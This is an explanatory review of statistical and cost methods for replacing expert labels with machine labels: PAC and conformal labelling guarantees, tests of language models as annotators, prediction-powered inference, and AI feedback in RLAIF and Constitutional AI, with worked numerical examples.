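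Confidence scores are most harmful when they mean different things in different parts of the data. If a model were always right about one group of items but reported low confidence, and always wrong about another but reported high confidence, experts would end up labelling nearly all the items it had right. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* therefore tests recalibration by group. It uses GPT-4o to sort the news articles into five groups by the political leaning of their source, then corrects the confidence scores within each group using a small expert-labelled sample. Savings rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

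Adding a second model helped far more. GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels on the news articles and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but a router that chose between them for each article saved 42%. The router is trained to need as few expert labels as possible, which is different from choosing the more accurate model. If the more accurate model always reports lower confidence, items sent to it can fall below the shared confidence threshold and be labelled by experts anyway. The router also learned a new confidence score during training, so the gain doesn't come only from having two models. Training the router requires a small set of fully labelled items.

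PAC labelling can also increase the number of expert labels needed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tried it in a procedure that tests an AI system until the chance of a still-unseen kind of failure is low enough. With a language model labelling the failures, the procedure needed 3,297 expert labels on average, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct from the start. It had to reserve part of the error tolerance for possible labelling mistakes, so testing took longer. A different method, which uses some expert labels to correct the final estimate but does not guarantee the labels' accuracy, needed only 896. That method is better for someone who needs only the estimate and not a labelled dataset.

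### Two meanings of "5% error"

PAC labelling limits the share of the whole dataset that is wrong. Threshold-based auto-labelling applies its limit to the machine labels alone. If the expert labels are all correct, the two are related by

dataset error = coverage × machine-labelling error.

When the machine labels 40% of a dataset, a 5% limit on errors across the whole dataset allows 12.5% of the machine's labels to be wrong. In a dataset of 10,000 items, that is 500 wrong labels among the machine's 4,000, whereas a 5% limit on the machine's labels alone would allow 200. The two limits are nearly the same at 90% coverage, where the dataset limit allows 5.6% of the machine's labels to be wrong, but at 20% coverage it allows 25%. A dataset limit is therefore loosest on hard tasks, where the machine labels the smallest share.

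For the news articles in the table, the fixed cut-off left only 3.0% of the dataset wrong. But GPT-4o had labelled just 17.8% of the articles, so about 17% of its labels were wrong, even though its stated confidence was above 90% for every one. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* includes an informal comparison on ImageNet, using a weaker image model. With a 5% error target for the whole dataset, PAC labelling left 12.9% of the machine labels wrong, which implies that the model labelled about 37% of the images.

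Limiting the error rate across the whole dataset is enough if all the labels go into one training set. If somebody will use the machine labels separately, or if no expert ever labels the remaining items, the limit should apply to the error rate among the machine labels.

### A guarantee for the machine labels alone

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, first posted in October 2025, describes a method called Conformal Labeling that guarantees a limit on the expected machine-labelling error. The expected error is the average over many repetitions with fresh random data.

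The method starts from a calibration set, a random sample with human labels, and picks out the items that the machine got wrong. It then compares each unlabelled item with these known mistakes. If the sample contains n₀ mistakes, the item's p-value is roughly

p = (number of known mistakes with higher confidence + 1) / (n₀ + 1).

The published formula replaces the added 1 with a random amount, which also breaks ties. A small p-value means that few mistakes get a confidence score that high, so the label is probably right.

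Suppose the machine was wrong on 200 of 1,000 calibration items and has 10,000 more to label, with a 5% target. The pool should contain about 2,000 mistakes. If the machine is to label 6,000 items, the target allows 300 mistakes among them, which is 15% of those in the pool. The method therefore checks whether the 6,000 smallest p-values are all at most 0.15. It looks for the largest number of items that passes this kind of check and accepts that many. In general, the k items with the smallest p-values qualify if the largest of those values is at most

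αk / (mq), with q = (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1),

where α is the target, m the number of items in the pool, n the size of the calibration set and q the estimated error rate of the machine.

The guarantee rests on the fact that an unlabelled item with a wrong machine label is just one more mistake from the same source as the known ones. Its confidence is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the chance of a p-value of 0.15 or less is at most 15%. A standard statistical result, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995, in a version for p-values that share a calibration set, then shows that the expected machine-labelling error is at most

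α × (m₀/m) × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1),

where m₀ is the unknown number of mistakes in the pool. The average of m₀/m is the machine's true error rate, π. The last factor varies independently of it, with an average of [1 – (1 – π)^(n+1)]/π. Multiplying the two averages cancels π and leaves α × [1 – (1 – π)^(n+1)], which is never more than α.

With a 10% error target, the method accepted 73% of ImageNet labels from one image classifier and 21% of a small language model's answers to medical exam questions. The average error was just under 10% in both cases.

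However, the guarantee covers the average error over many attempts, and most buyers label a dataset only once. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with 1,000 calibration items and a 10% target, the error exceeded 10% in 48% of runs but stayed below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With 100 calibration items, nine runs out of ten stayed below 13.9%. Anyone who needs the error in a single dataset to be below 10% should set a lower target or use a bound that holds with a stated probability.

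### The economics of the split

A guarantee fixes the quality of the labels but not the bill. Someone who trains a labelling model has to pay for the computing as well as for the human labels, and Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020), in *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, set out to minimise the sum. Their system, MCAL, works with the equation

total cost = number of items people label × price per label + cost of training,

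subject to a dataset error below 5%, with human labels assumed perfect.

More training labels improve the model, so it can label more of the remaining items, but each further batch helps less. Each batch also costs more than the last, because the model retrains on all its labels every time. With batches of 1,000, reaching 10,000 labels means training on 1,000 items, then 2,000, and so on, which adds up to 55,000. Reaching 20,000 labels brings the total to 210,000. Larger batches reduce this cost because they require fewer rounds of training.

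To find the cheapest point without overshooting it, MCAL predicts how the error will fall. It fits the curve

error = a × B^(–g) × e^(–B/k),

where B is the number of training labels and a, g and k are constants estimated from the rounds so far. Without the last factor, each doubling of B would cut the error by the same proportion. The last factor makes the error fall faster at large B, which matched the measurements better. MCAL fits separate curves for the 5% of items the model is most confident about, the top 10%, and so on up to all of them. For any B, the curves show how many items the machine could label within the tolerance, and therefore what the whole job would cost.

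In MCAL, people first label a random 5% of the data for testing and 1% for training, then label batches of items the model is unsure about. Once the predicted minimum cost changes by less than 5% between rounds, MCAL adjusts the batch size to save on retraining. It stops when another batch would raise the total cost, and people label the items the machine can't.

The machine labelled 85% of Fashion-MNIST, an easy set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. At $0.04 per human label, this cut the labelling cost from $2,800 to about $400. Qiu and colleagues describe their largest saving as sixfold, although these two figures make it sevenfold. On CIFAR-10, the machine labelled 65% of the images and the cost fell from $2,400 to $792.

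CIFAR-100, with 100 categories, was so hard that people labelled 90% of it. The paper reports a 30% saving, from $2,400 to $1,698, but this doesn't fit its equation. Human labels for 90% of the images would cost $2,160 before any training, so the saving can't be more than 10%. The totals for the other two datasets are also slightly below the cost of their human labels, so all these amounts are approximate at best.

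Lowering the price of human labels unexpectedly increased the share of the dataset that the machine labelled. With a cheaper service that charged $0.003 per image, MCAL bought training labels for 58% of CIFAR-100 instead of 32%. This made the model better, and the machine's share rose from 10% to 20%.

A ready-made language model needs no training, so the choice now is often between models with different running costs. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends PAC labelling to three sources of labels, using two thresholds on uncertainty. A fast model labels the least uncertain items, people label the most uncertain, and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, labels those in between. The method computes an upper bound on the error for each pair of thresholds on a grid, then chooses the cheapest pair whose bound is within the tolerance.

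On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC cut the cost by 78.5% compared with all-human labelling. PAC labelling saved 70.9% with only the fast model and 67.2% with only the reasoning model, and a method designed to give AI judges a similar guarantee saved 43.4%. On a set of general exam questions, adding the third source of labels barely increased the saving, from 49.0% to 49.4%.

Zeng and colleagues measure these savings in tokens (word fragments) of model output, not money, and count each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed. They include only the items labelled after the thresholds were set, which leaves out the human labels needed to set them. The quality of the confidence scores mattered more than the number of models. On a set of logic puzzles, PAC labelling with the reasoning model saved 45% when the scores were based on the probabilities of the generated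 words. When the model stated its confidence in words instead, the total was 22% higher than if people had labelled everything.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods treat expert labels as correct. This is a large assumption when the guarantee covers the whole dataset, because the error rate then leaves out the experts' mistakes. If experts label 60% of a dataset and get 5% of those items wrong, their errors affect 3% of the whole dataset. A dataset guaranteed to have at most 5% wrong labels could then have 8%, and the procedure would not detect it.

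As with the threshold loop, a limit on the average error doesn't stop mistakes from concentrating in one group. When Conformal Labeling was tested on MMLU, the overall error was within the 10% target, but the error on machine-learning questions was above it. Calibrating each subject separately brought the error below 10% in all three subjects tested. This isn't always possible, because a rare category may have too few items for its own human-labelled sample.

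The guarantee also doesn't cover data that arrives later. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* reports an experiment that used ordinary photographs for calibration and artificially brightened ones for labelling. The error rose only to about 11.7%, against a 10% target. This was a mild test, since brightening changes the pictures but not the mix of categories.

Medical images can change in both ways at once. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) divided a slide of pancreas tissue with more than 100,000 cells into 206 regions and followed the order in which a pathologist might examine them. The mix of cell types sometimes changed abruptly from one region to the next, and so did the model's scores for cells of the same type. A threshold set on the first regions would have been unreliable on later ones.

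Their method has the model list the plausible types for every cell in each new batch, and a cell can skip expert review if its list has at most one entry. Experts also review a random 10% of the batch, including cells that would otherwise have skipped review, to check how often the lists miss the true type. If they miss it too often, the method lengthens the next batch's lists, which sends more cells to experts. In tests on three tissues, up to 70% of cells skipped review while the cumulative error, measured as a share of all cells, stayed below the 10% target. A variant applies the limit to each cell type separately, to protect rare but important ones. The guarantee holds only over the long run, so the error in a single batch can be well above the target just after the data changes.

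## Language models as annotators

A general language model can label data from a prompt that describes the categories, perhaps with a few examples. The threshold loop needed human labels to train its classifier, so people were already labelling when the project needed a validation set. A language model doesn't need those training labels, so a project can give it every item at once. Building a validation set then becomes a separate task that is easy to skip. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, complain that many studies using language-model labels never measure how well they match human ones.

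### Early claims about ChatGPT

The first reports were enthusiastic. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published "ChatGPT outperforms crowd-workers for text-annotation tasks", and Törnberg claimed that GPT-4 also outperformed experts at annotating political tweets. Kuzman and colleagues found that ChatGPT was surprisingly good at identifying the genre of texts in Slovenian, a language with few labelled datasets.

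*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported less favourable results. The researchers had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, label six English datasets of roughly 1,000 training items each. They trained one classifier on its labels and another on human labels, then scored both from 0 to 100 with macro F1, which weights rare and common categories equally. Replacing the human labels with GPT-3.5's lowered the score from 88.2 to 82.6 for classifying news topics, from 83.4 to 65.9 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 71.3 to 54.1 for spotting online conversations that turn hostile. The comparison treated human labels as correct, so it could not have shown the model outperforming people.

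GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. But the dependence on the task has outlasted it, as later comparisons with much stronger models show.

### How the alternative annotator test works

On many tasks people disagree with each other, which makes a model's accuracy hard to interpret. If a model matches the majority label on 70% of items, that may be poor, or it may be as good as any single person manages. The alternative annotator test therefore compares the model with individual people. It needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

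1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical scores, measure how close each comes to the others' scores instead.
3. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
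4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person – ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper, so a slightly worse label may be worth having.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model won. A rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

Suppose three trained annotators have labelled 100 items. With the first one left out, the model and that person match the other two equally well on 80 items, the model does better on 8, and the person does better on 12. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.92. To test the difference, give each item a value d of 1 if the person did better, –1 if the model did, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is

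t = (average of d – ε) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of items. Here the average is 0.04 and s is about 0.45. With an allowance of 0.15, t is about –2.5. A result this low would occur less than 1% of the time if the person's true lead were 0.15, so the model wins against this annotator, even though the person did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.10, t is only about –1.3 and the model doesn't win.

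Running three tests gives the model three chances to win by luck, so step 5 tightens the standard. It uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is similar to the one behind Conformal Labeling and allows for dependence between the tests. With three annotators and a 5% level, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. If the p-values are 0.008, 0.015 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three annotators, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

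The results depend heavily on the choice of ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every one failed below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves the most money. This gives a model the most leeway when it replaces the most skilled people. That seems the wrong way round where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, though they say a different value may be justified depending on how serious mistakes are.

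### Where models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. When the prompt also included four worked examples, at least one model passed on a ninth, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared pairs of conversations with AI systems.

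A model could pass on a whole dataset and still fail on part of it. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, such as the presence of a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In a set of judgements about emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models did well on sensitivity, but on four of the ten questions none of them passed.

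The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out much crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It takes three human labels per item and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement again. Disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, may grow by at most a tenth, so if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it may fall to 0.56 with the model's. AltRA-Test repeats this comparison on random resamples of the data, and the model passes if at least 95% of them stay within the limit.

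Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each dataset. The table gives agreement scores for some of the text datasets when the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| What annotators judged | Three people | One replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | One replaced by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
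| Abuse in conversations with AI | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Ethics of real-life anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Preferences between responses | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Every model passed on the restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness or loneliness, even though people agreed with each other almost perfectly about loneliness. People disagreed far more on the ethical judgements, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement there, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain where models fail.

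The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, or 47%, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because the best method was chosen after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it can replace annotators on a given task.

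One dataset made it possible to check these verdicts against the correct answers. It contains CIFAR-10 photographs with both their original labels and new human ones, and the average annotator labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### What a pass leaves open

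Like the threshold loop, both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make, and they can penalise a model for avoiding it. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the majority label, so it gains nothing by being right when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors. Only better annotators or outside evidence of the right answer could reveal them.

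When annotators are merely inconsistent, the problem is instead that a model can pass while often disagreeing with the majority label. In one of the original ten datasets, crowd workers sorted relationships between pairs of words into 16 types, and any two workers agreed only a third of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on this dataset while matching the majority label on just 39% of items, whereas GPT-4o matched it on 68% of the paired conversations and failed. A buyer who needs at most 5% wrong labels therefore can't tell from a pass whether a model meets that limit. The guarantees in the previous section address this, if trustworthy expert labels are available.

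Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model giving random labels could pass the test when human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using it only where agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes several of their own datasets of preferences between AI-generated images, videos and voices. Low human agreement can also make a good model fail the original test, because the remaining annotators are too inconsistent to show whose labels match theirs better.

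Test results can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In the summary ratings, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave that score very often. It was the only model to pass on consistency with plain instructions, but its scores for the summaries as a whole had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels. This would be necessary if the main aim were to find inconsistent summaries.

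### Losing real disagreement

Disagreement between annotators is noise for many purposes, but it can also reflect real differences of opinion. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, neither group has made a mistake. A model that always gives the majority label will mark every such joke as offensive, and nobody who reads only the resulting dataset will know that 40% of people disagreed.

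This flattening helps models pass the tests. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded with reasoning prompts, adding the model's label raised agreement above the human level. Higher agreement is useful if the labels are noisy measurements of one correct answer. For a study of how opinions vary, however, the researchers regard an increase in agreement as no better than a decrease, and they offer a stricter version of the test that a model fails if it causes either.

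The majority's view can also replace that of a particular group. One dataset on the safety of AI conversations records its annotators' age, education, gender and race, which define 13 overlapping groups. When Omar and colleagues drew annotators from the whole pool, four models passed with their best prompts. When they required models to pass within every group, only Gemma 3 12B did. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, all failed among Latinx annotators.

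Testing each group separately requires at least three labels per item from that group, and many datasets don't record who the annotators were. Asking a model the same question many times doesn't easily replace asking many people. When Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, it gave the same answer every time for most items. Keeping every human label, rather than only the majority label, preserves the disagreement on the items that people have labelled.

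### Finding the labels that are probably wrong

A model that can't fully replace human annotators may still be reliable on some items, so hybrid labelling needs a way to find them. The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is. This worked badly with GPT-3.5. On news topics, 94.3% of its confidence scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a threshold could hardly separate the labels. When it judged whether sentences had the same meaning, the labels with higher stated confidence were wrong more often. GPT-4o's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the news articles in the PAC labelling tests.

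*CoAnnotating* compares stated confidence with a measure of how much the model's answers vary. Li and colleagues asked each question in seven ways, for instance as an instruction, as a multiple-choice question, and with a suggested answer for the model to confirm. They measured the spread of the answers by entropy,

H = –Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the prompts that produced each answer. Seven identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of five to two gives 0.60, and a split of four to three gives 0.68. Items with low entropy go to the machine and the rest to people.

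The table shows the macro F1 of classifiers trained on data where GPT-3.5 labelled 40% of each training set and people labelled the rest. The methods differ in which 40% they assign to GPT-3.5.

| Task | People label all | Random 40% | Highest stated confidence | Lowest entropy, varied prompts | Lowest entropy, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.2 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 85.5 |
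| Types of question | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Stance on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.3 |
| Change in a word's meaning | 57.5 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 53.5 |
| Same meaning or not | 83.4 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 72.7 |
| Conversations turning hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 55.4 |

Varied prompts gave the best result on all six tasks, and on news topics the machine's labels did no damage. But their advantage over stated confidence was often small, and stated confidence sometimes did better. When the machine supplied 60% of the labels for classifying questions by type, stated confidence scored 86.5 and varied prompts 80.8. Repeating the same prompt was little better than choosing at random on most tasks, because GPT-3.5 usually repeated its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

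Entropy measures how stable an answer is, so it misses any mistake the model repeats under every rewording. Comparing different models can catch some of these. Yi (2026) used this method in *Double Triangle Annotation* to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, whose entries list doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two models from different companies read each page. If they agree on a field, their answer becomes the label, and if they differ, a person decides. A second pair of models and another person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

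How well this method works depends on how independent the models' mistakes are. On a test page with about 380 fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 8.7% of the words wrong and Qwen3-VL got 4.4% wrong. If these were their error rates per field and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.4% of fields (0.087 × 0.044), and they would give the same wrong answer even less often. But if Qwen3-VL made only mistakes that Claude also made, the two would agree on a wrong answer in 4.4% of fields, more than ten times as many.

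People had to correct 18% of the fields for one pair of models and 26% for the other, and after the final review only 0.3% of words were wrong. Two mistakes survived, and both show how supposedly independent readers can make the same error. In one, a hyphen at a line break made the name "Taibout" look as if a letter in the middle had faded. Claude and Qwen3-VL, the first pair, both read "Taitbout", so no person saw the field. In the second pair, Llama 4 Maverick also read "Taitbout" and Grok 4 read something else, and the person choosing between them picked "Taitbout". The results from the two pairs now matched, and the mistake passed the final check as well. In the other case, both models in the second pair missed a faint accent on a surname, and so did the final reviewer.

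Yi then applied the method to a larger set of 13,595 fields, and each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of them. This rate makes the method look better than it is, because Yi had first removed 150 of the 210 columns of text, mostly those on which the models disagreed too much. Before the removal, the models agreed on 75% to 80% of fields. A person checked 60 randomly chosen fields on which models had agreed and found no mistakes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 4.9% of such fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty.

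Neither project compared agreement across models with varied prompts on the same data. Agreement across models has the better rationale, since models from different companies should be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes than one model is to repeat its own. It requires running at least two models, and people still need to check a random sample of the labels, because agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Yi cites earlier work by Mohta and colleagues that found lower-quality labels outside English, and several models could well share a weakness in the same language.

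### Conclusions that depend on the prompt

Researchers often label text to compare groups or test a theory, and even a small labelling error can mislead them if it affects one group more than another. Suppose two newspapers have each published 10,000 articles, and 20% of each paper's articles are critical of the government. A model finds 90% of the critical articles in the first paper but only 70% in the second, where much of the criticism is ironic, and it never marks an uncritical article as critical. It therefore labels 18% of the first paper's articles as critical and 14% of the second's. With this many articles, the difference will be statistically significant on any standard test, even though the two papers are equally critical. Mentioning irony in the prompt might remove the difference.

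A researcher can usually choose from dozens of reasonable combinations of model and prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often at least one of them leads to a wrong conclusion, such as finding an effect that isn't there, missing a real one, or getting its direction wrong. This was possible in 96.3% of cases with a free choice of model and prompt, and in 66.5% when the choice was limited to the best models. The figure was still 58.4% under a stricter condition involving at least two of the best models, so a second model seems to offer only modest protection.

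These figures describe what is possible, and the typical error rate is lower. Researchers could also reach a correct conclusion in 98.9% of cases with all models and in 95.1% with the best ones. But a researcher without human labels can't tell which conclusion is correct. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can easily reach a wrong conclusion without meaning to cheat. Committing to a model and prompt before seeing the results prevents this selection, but it doesn't correct labelling errors caused by irony in the second newspaper.

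### Correcting the average without correcting the labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can remove this kind of bias from an estimate. People label a random sample, and the difference between their labels and the machine's shows how far off the machine is on average. For labels of 1 (critical) and 0 (not critical), the corrected estimate is

average machine label in the pool + average of (human label – machine label) in the sample.

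The machine's average for the second newspaper is 14%. Suppose people label a separate random sample of 500 of the paper's articles and find 30 critical ones that the machine missed. The correction is 30/500, or 6 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 20%. A similar sample from the first newspaper should add about 2 points to its 18%, removing the false difference between the two papers. Each newspaper needs its own sample, because applying one correction to both would leave the gap unchanged.

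The human sample alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one. Its standard error would be 1.8 percentage points, the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/500. The corrected estimate has two sources of uncertainty, so its standard error is

√(variance of machine labels/N + variance of the differences/n),

where N is the size of the pool and n the size of the sample. The pool is large, so the first part is tiny. The differences are 0 for 94% of articles, which keeps the second part small too, and the standard error is 1.1 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take nearly 1,300 of them. A bad machine would lose this advantage. If its labels were unrelated to the human ones, the differences could vary more than the human labels do, and the simple correction would make the estimate less precise.

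Calderon and colleagues treat correcting an estimate as a separate statistical question from justifying the replacement of annotators with a model. A corrected average can be accurate even when the model fails their test badly, and a model that passes may still have a small bias that distorts a comparison between groups.

The correction also does not change any labels. In the second newspaper, about 600 critical articles are still marked as uncritical. The sample of 500 is enough to estimate this number, but it identifies only the 30 mislabelled articles it contains. An estimate is enough to work out what share of the articles are critical, but training a classifier requires the individual labels. Because the 600 wrong labels are mostly on ironic articles, a classifier trained on them would learn to treat ironic criticism as uncritical.

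## How AI feedback replaces human preferences

A language model can also label preference pairs, and its labels then shape another model's behaviour. If the labelling model favours long answers, for instance, the model trained on its labels will learn to write them.

### How a model makes a preference label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model is prompted to compare two responses in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The prompt begins with instructions, which may simply ask which response is better or may resemble the guidelines that human annotators receive. The conversation or document follows, then the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and the words "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 1.

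The order of the responses can change the result, so the model judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose it is comparing summaries A and B of the same post, answering "1" for the summary shown first and "2" for the other. With A first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, and the rest goes to other words. A's share is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. With B first, "1" gets 0.54 and "2" gets 0.36, so A's share is 0.36/0.90, or 0.40. The average is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Using only the first order would have overstated the preference for A, and using only the second would have made B the winner.

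The pair of averages is a soft label, which records how strongly the model favours one response. The reward model trains on it with a small change to the usual loss. If d is A's score minus B's, the loss is

–0.6 log σ(d) – 0.4 log σ(–d).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means a score gap of about 0.41. If the reward model scores A two points above B, training narrows the gap. Training on a hard label, which records only that A won, would keep widening it.

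The model can also write out its reasoning before it chooses. With basic instructions, this raised its agreement with human preferences by just over one percentage point on each of the three tasks Lee and colleagues tested. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped on only one of them.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already used labels of this kind on a large scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would often help with harmful requests too.

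In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. For example, one prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app for it. Researchers told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It advised against hacking when told to rewrite the answer. The model went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, each time with an instruction drawn at random from 16 written principles. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

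The second stage worked like RLHF, but with machine labels for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model generated two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them using a principle picked at random from a second set of 16. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

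People therefore still supplied all the helpfulness labels, while a machine supplied all the harmlessness labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, as well as the examples that showed the models how to do each task. But they now influenced what counted as harmful through a short list of written principles rather than many separate judgements. Bai and colleagues argue that this makes the training goals easier to inspect, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise their combined effect. It also makes the goals easier to change. When too much training made the model preachy and overly harsh, the team rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve.

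The text is less transparent than it looks, though. A principle about what a wise and ethical person would say doesn't specify the response, so the labelling model's choice depends on its own training. A few researchers also have far more influence over 16 principles than any one annotator has over a large dataset. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redevelop them.

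Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the labelling model reasoned first, it usually reached a verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The team got the best results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, so that even one near 1 counted as only 0.60. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The human labels came from an earlier project whose annotators had picked the more harmless response, which was often an evasive one such as "I can't answer that". In the new evaluation, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The model trained on human labels was therefore penalised for evasiveness that it had probably learned from those labels.

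### The first direct comparison

*Constitutional AI* left open whether machine labels could match human ones when everything else stayed the same. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on existing human preferences and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the resulting models with each other and with a baseline that had only been fine-tuned. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named.

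| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from the smallest PaLM 2 against baseline | 68% | – |
| Direct AI scoring against baseline | 74% | 66% |

The small differences between human and AI feedback were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately and judged 88% of responses harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

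Lee and colleagues tested the AI labels only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and the labels agreed with the human preference on 78% of them. They call this good in absolute terms, because people agreed with each other on an estimated 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the pairs used to test the AI were presumably easier.

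Agreement with human labels poorly predicted how well the trained model performed. On harmlessness, the AI matched human labels only about 72% of the time at best, yet its labels produced a more harmless model than human labels did. On summaries, replacing PaLM 2 Large with the smallest version as the labeller lowered agreement from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the trained model's win rate against the baseline fell only from 71% to 68%.

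In direct scoring, the last row of the table, the AI judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from responses written before reinforcement learning began and become less reliable as the responses change. On summaries, direct scoring by the smallest PaLM 2 beat a reward model trained on the same judge's preferences in 60% of comparisons. The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training.

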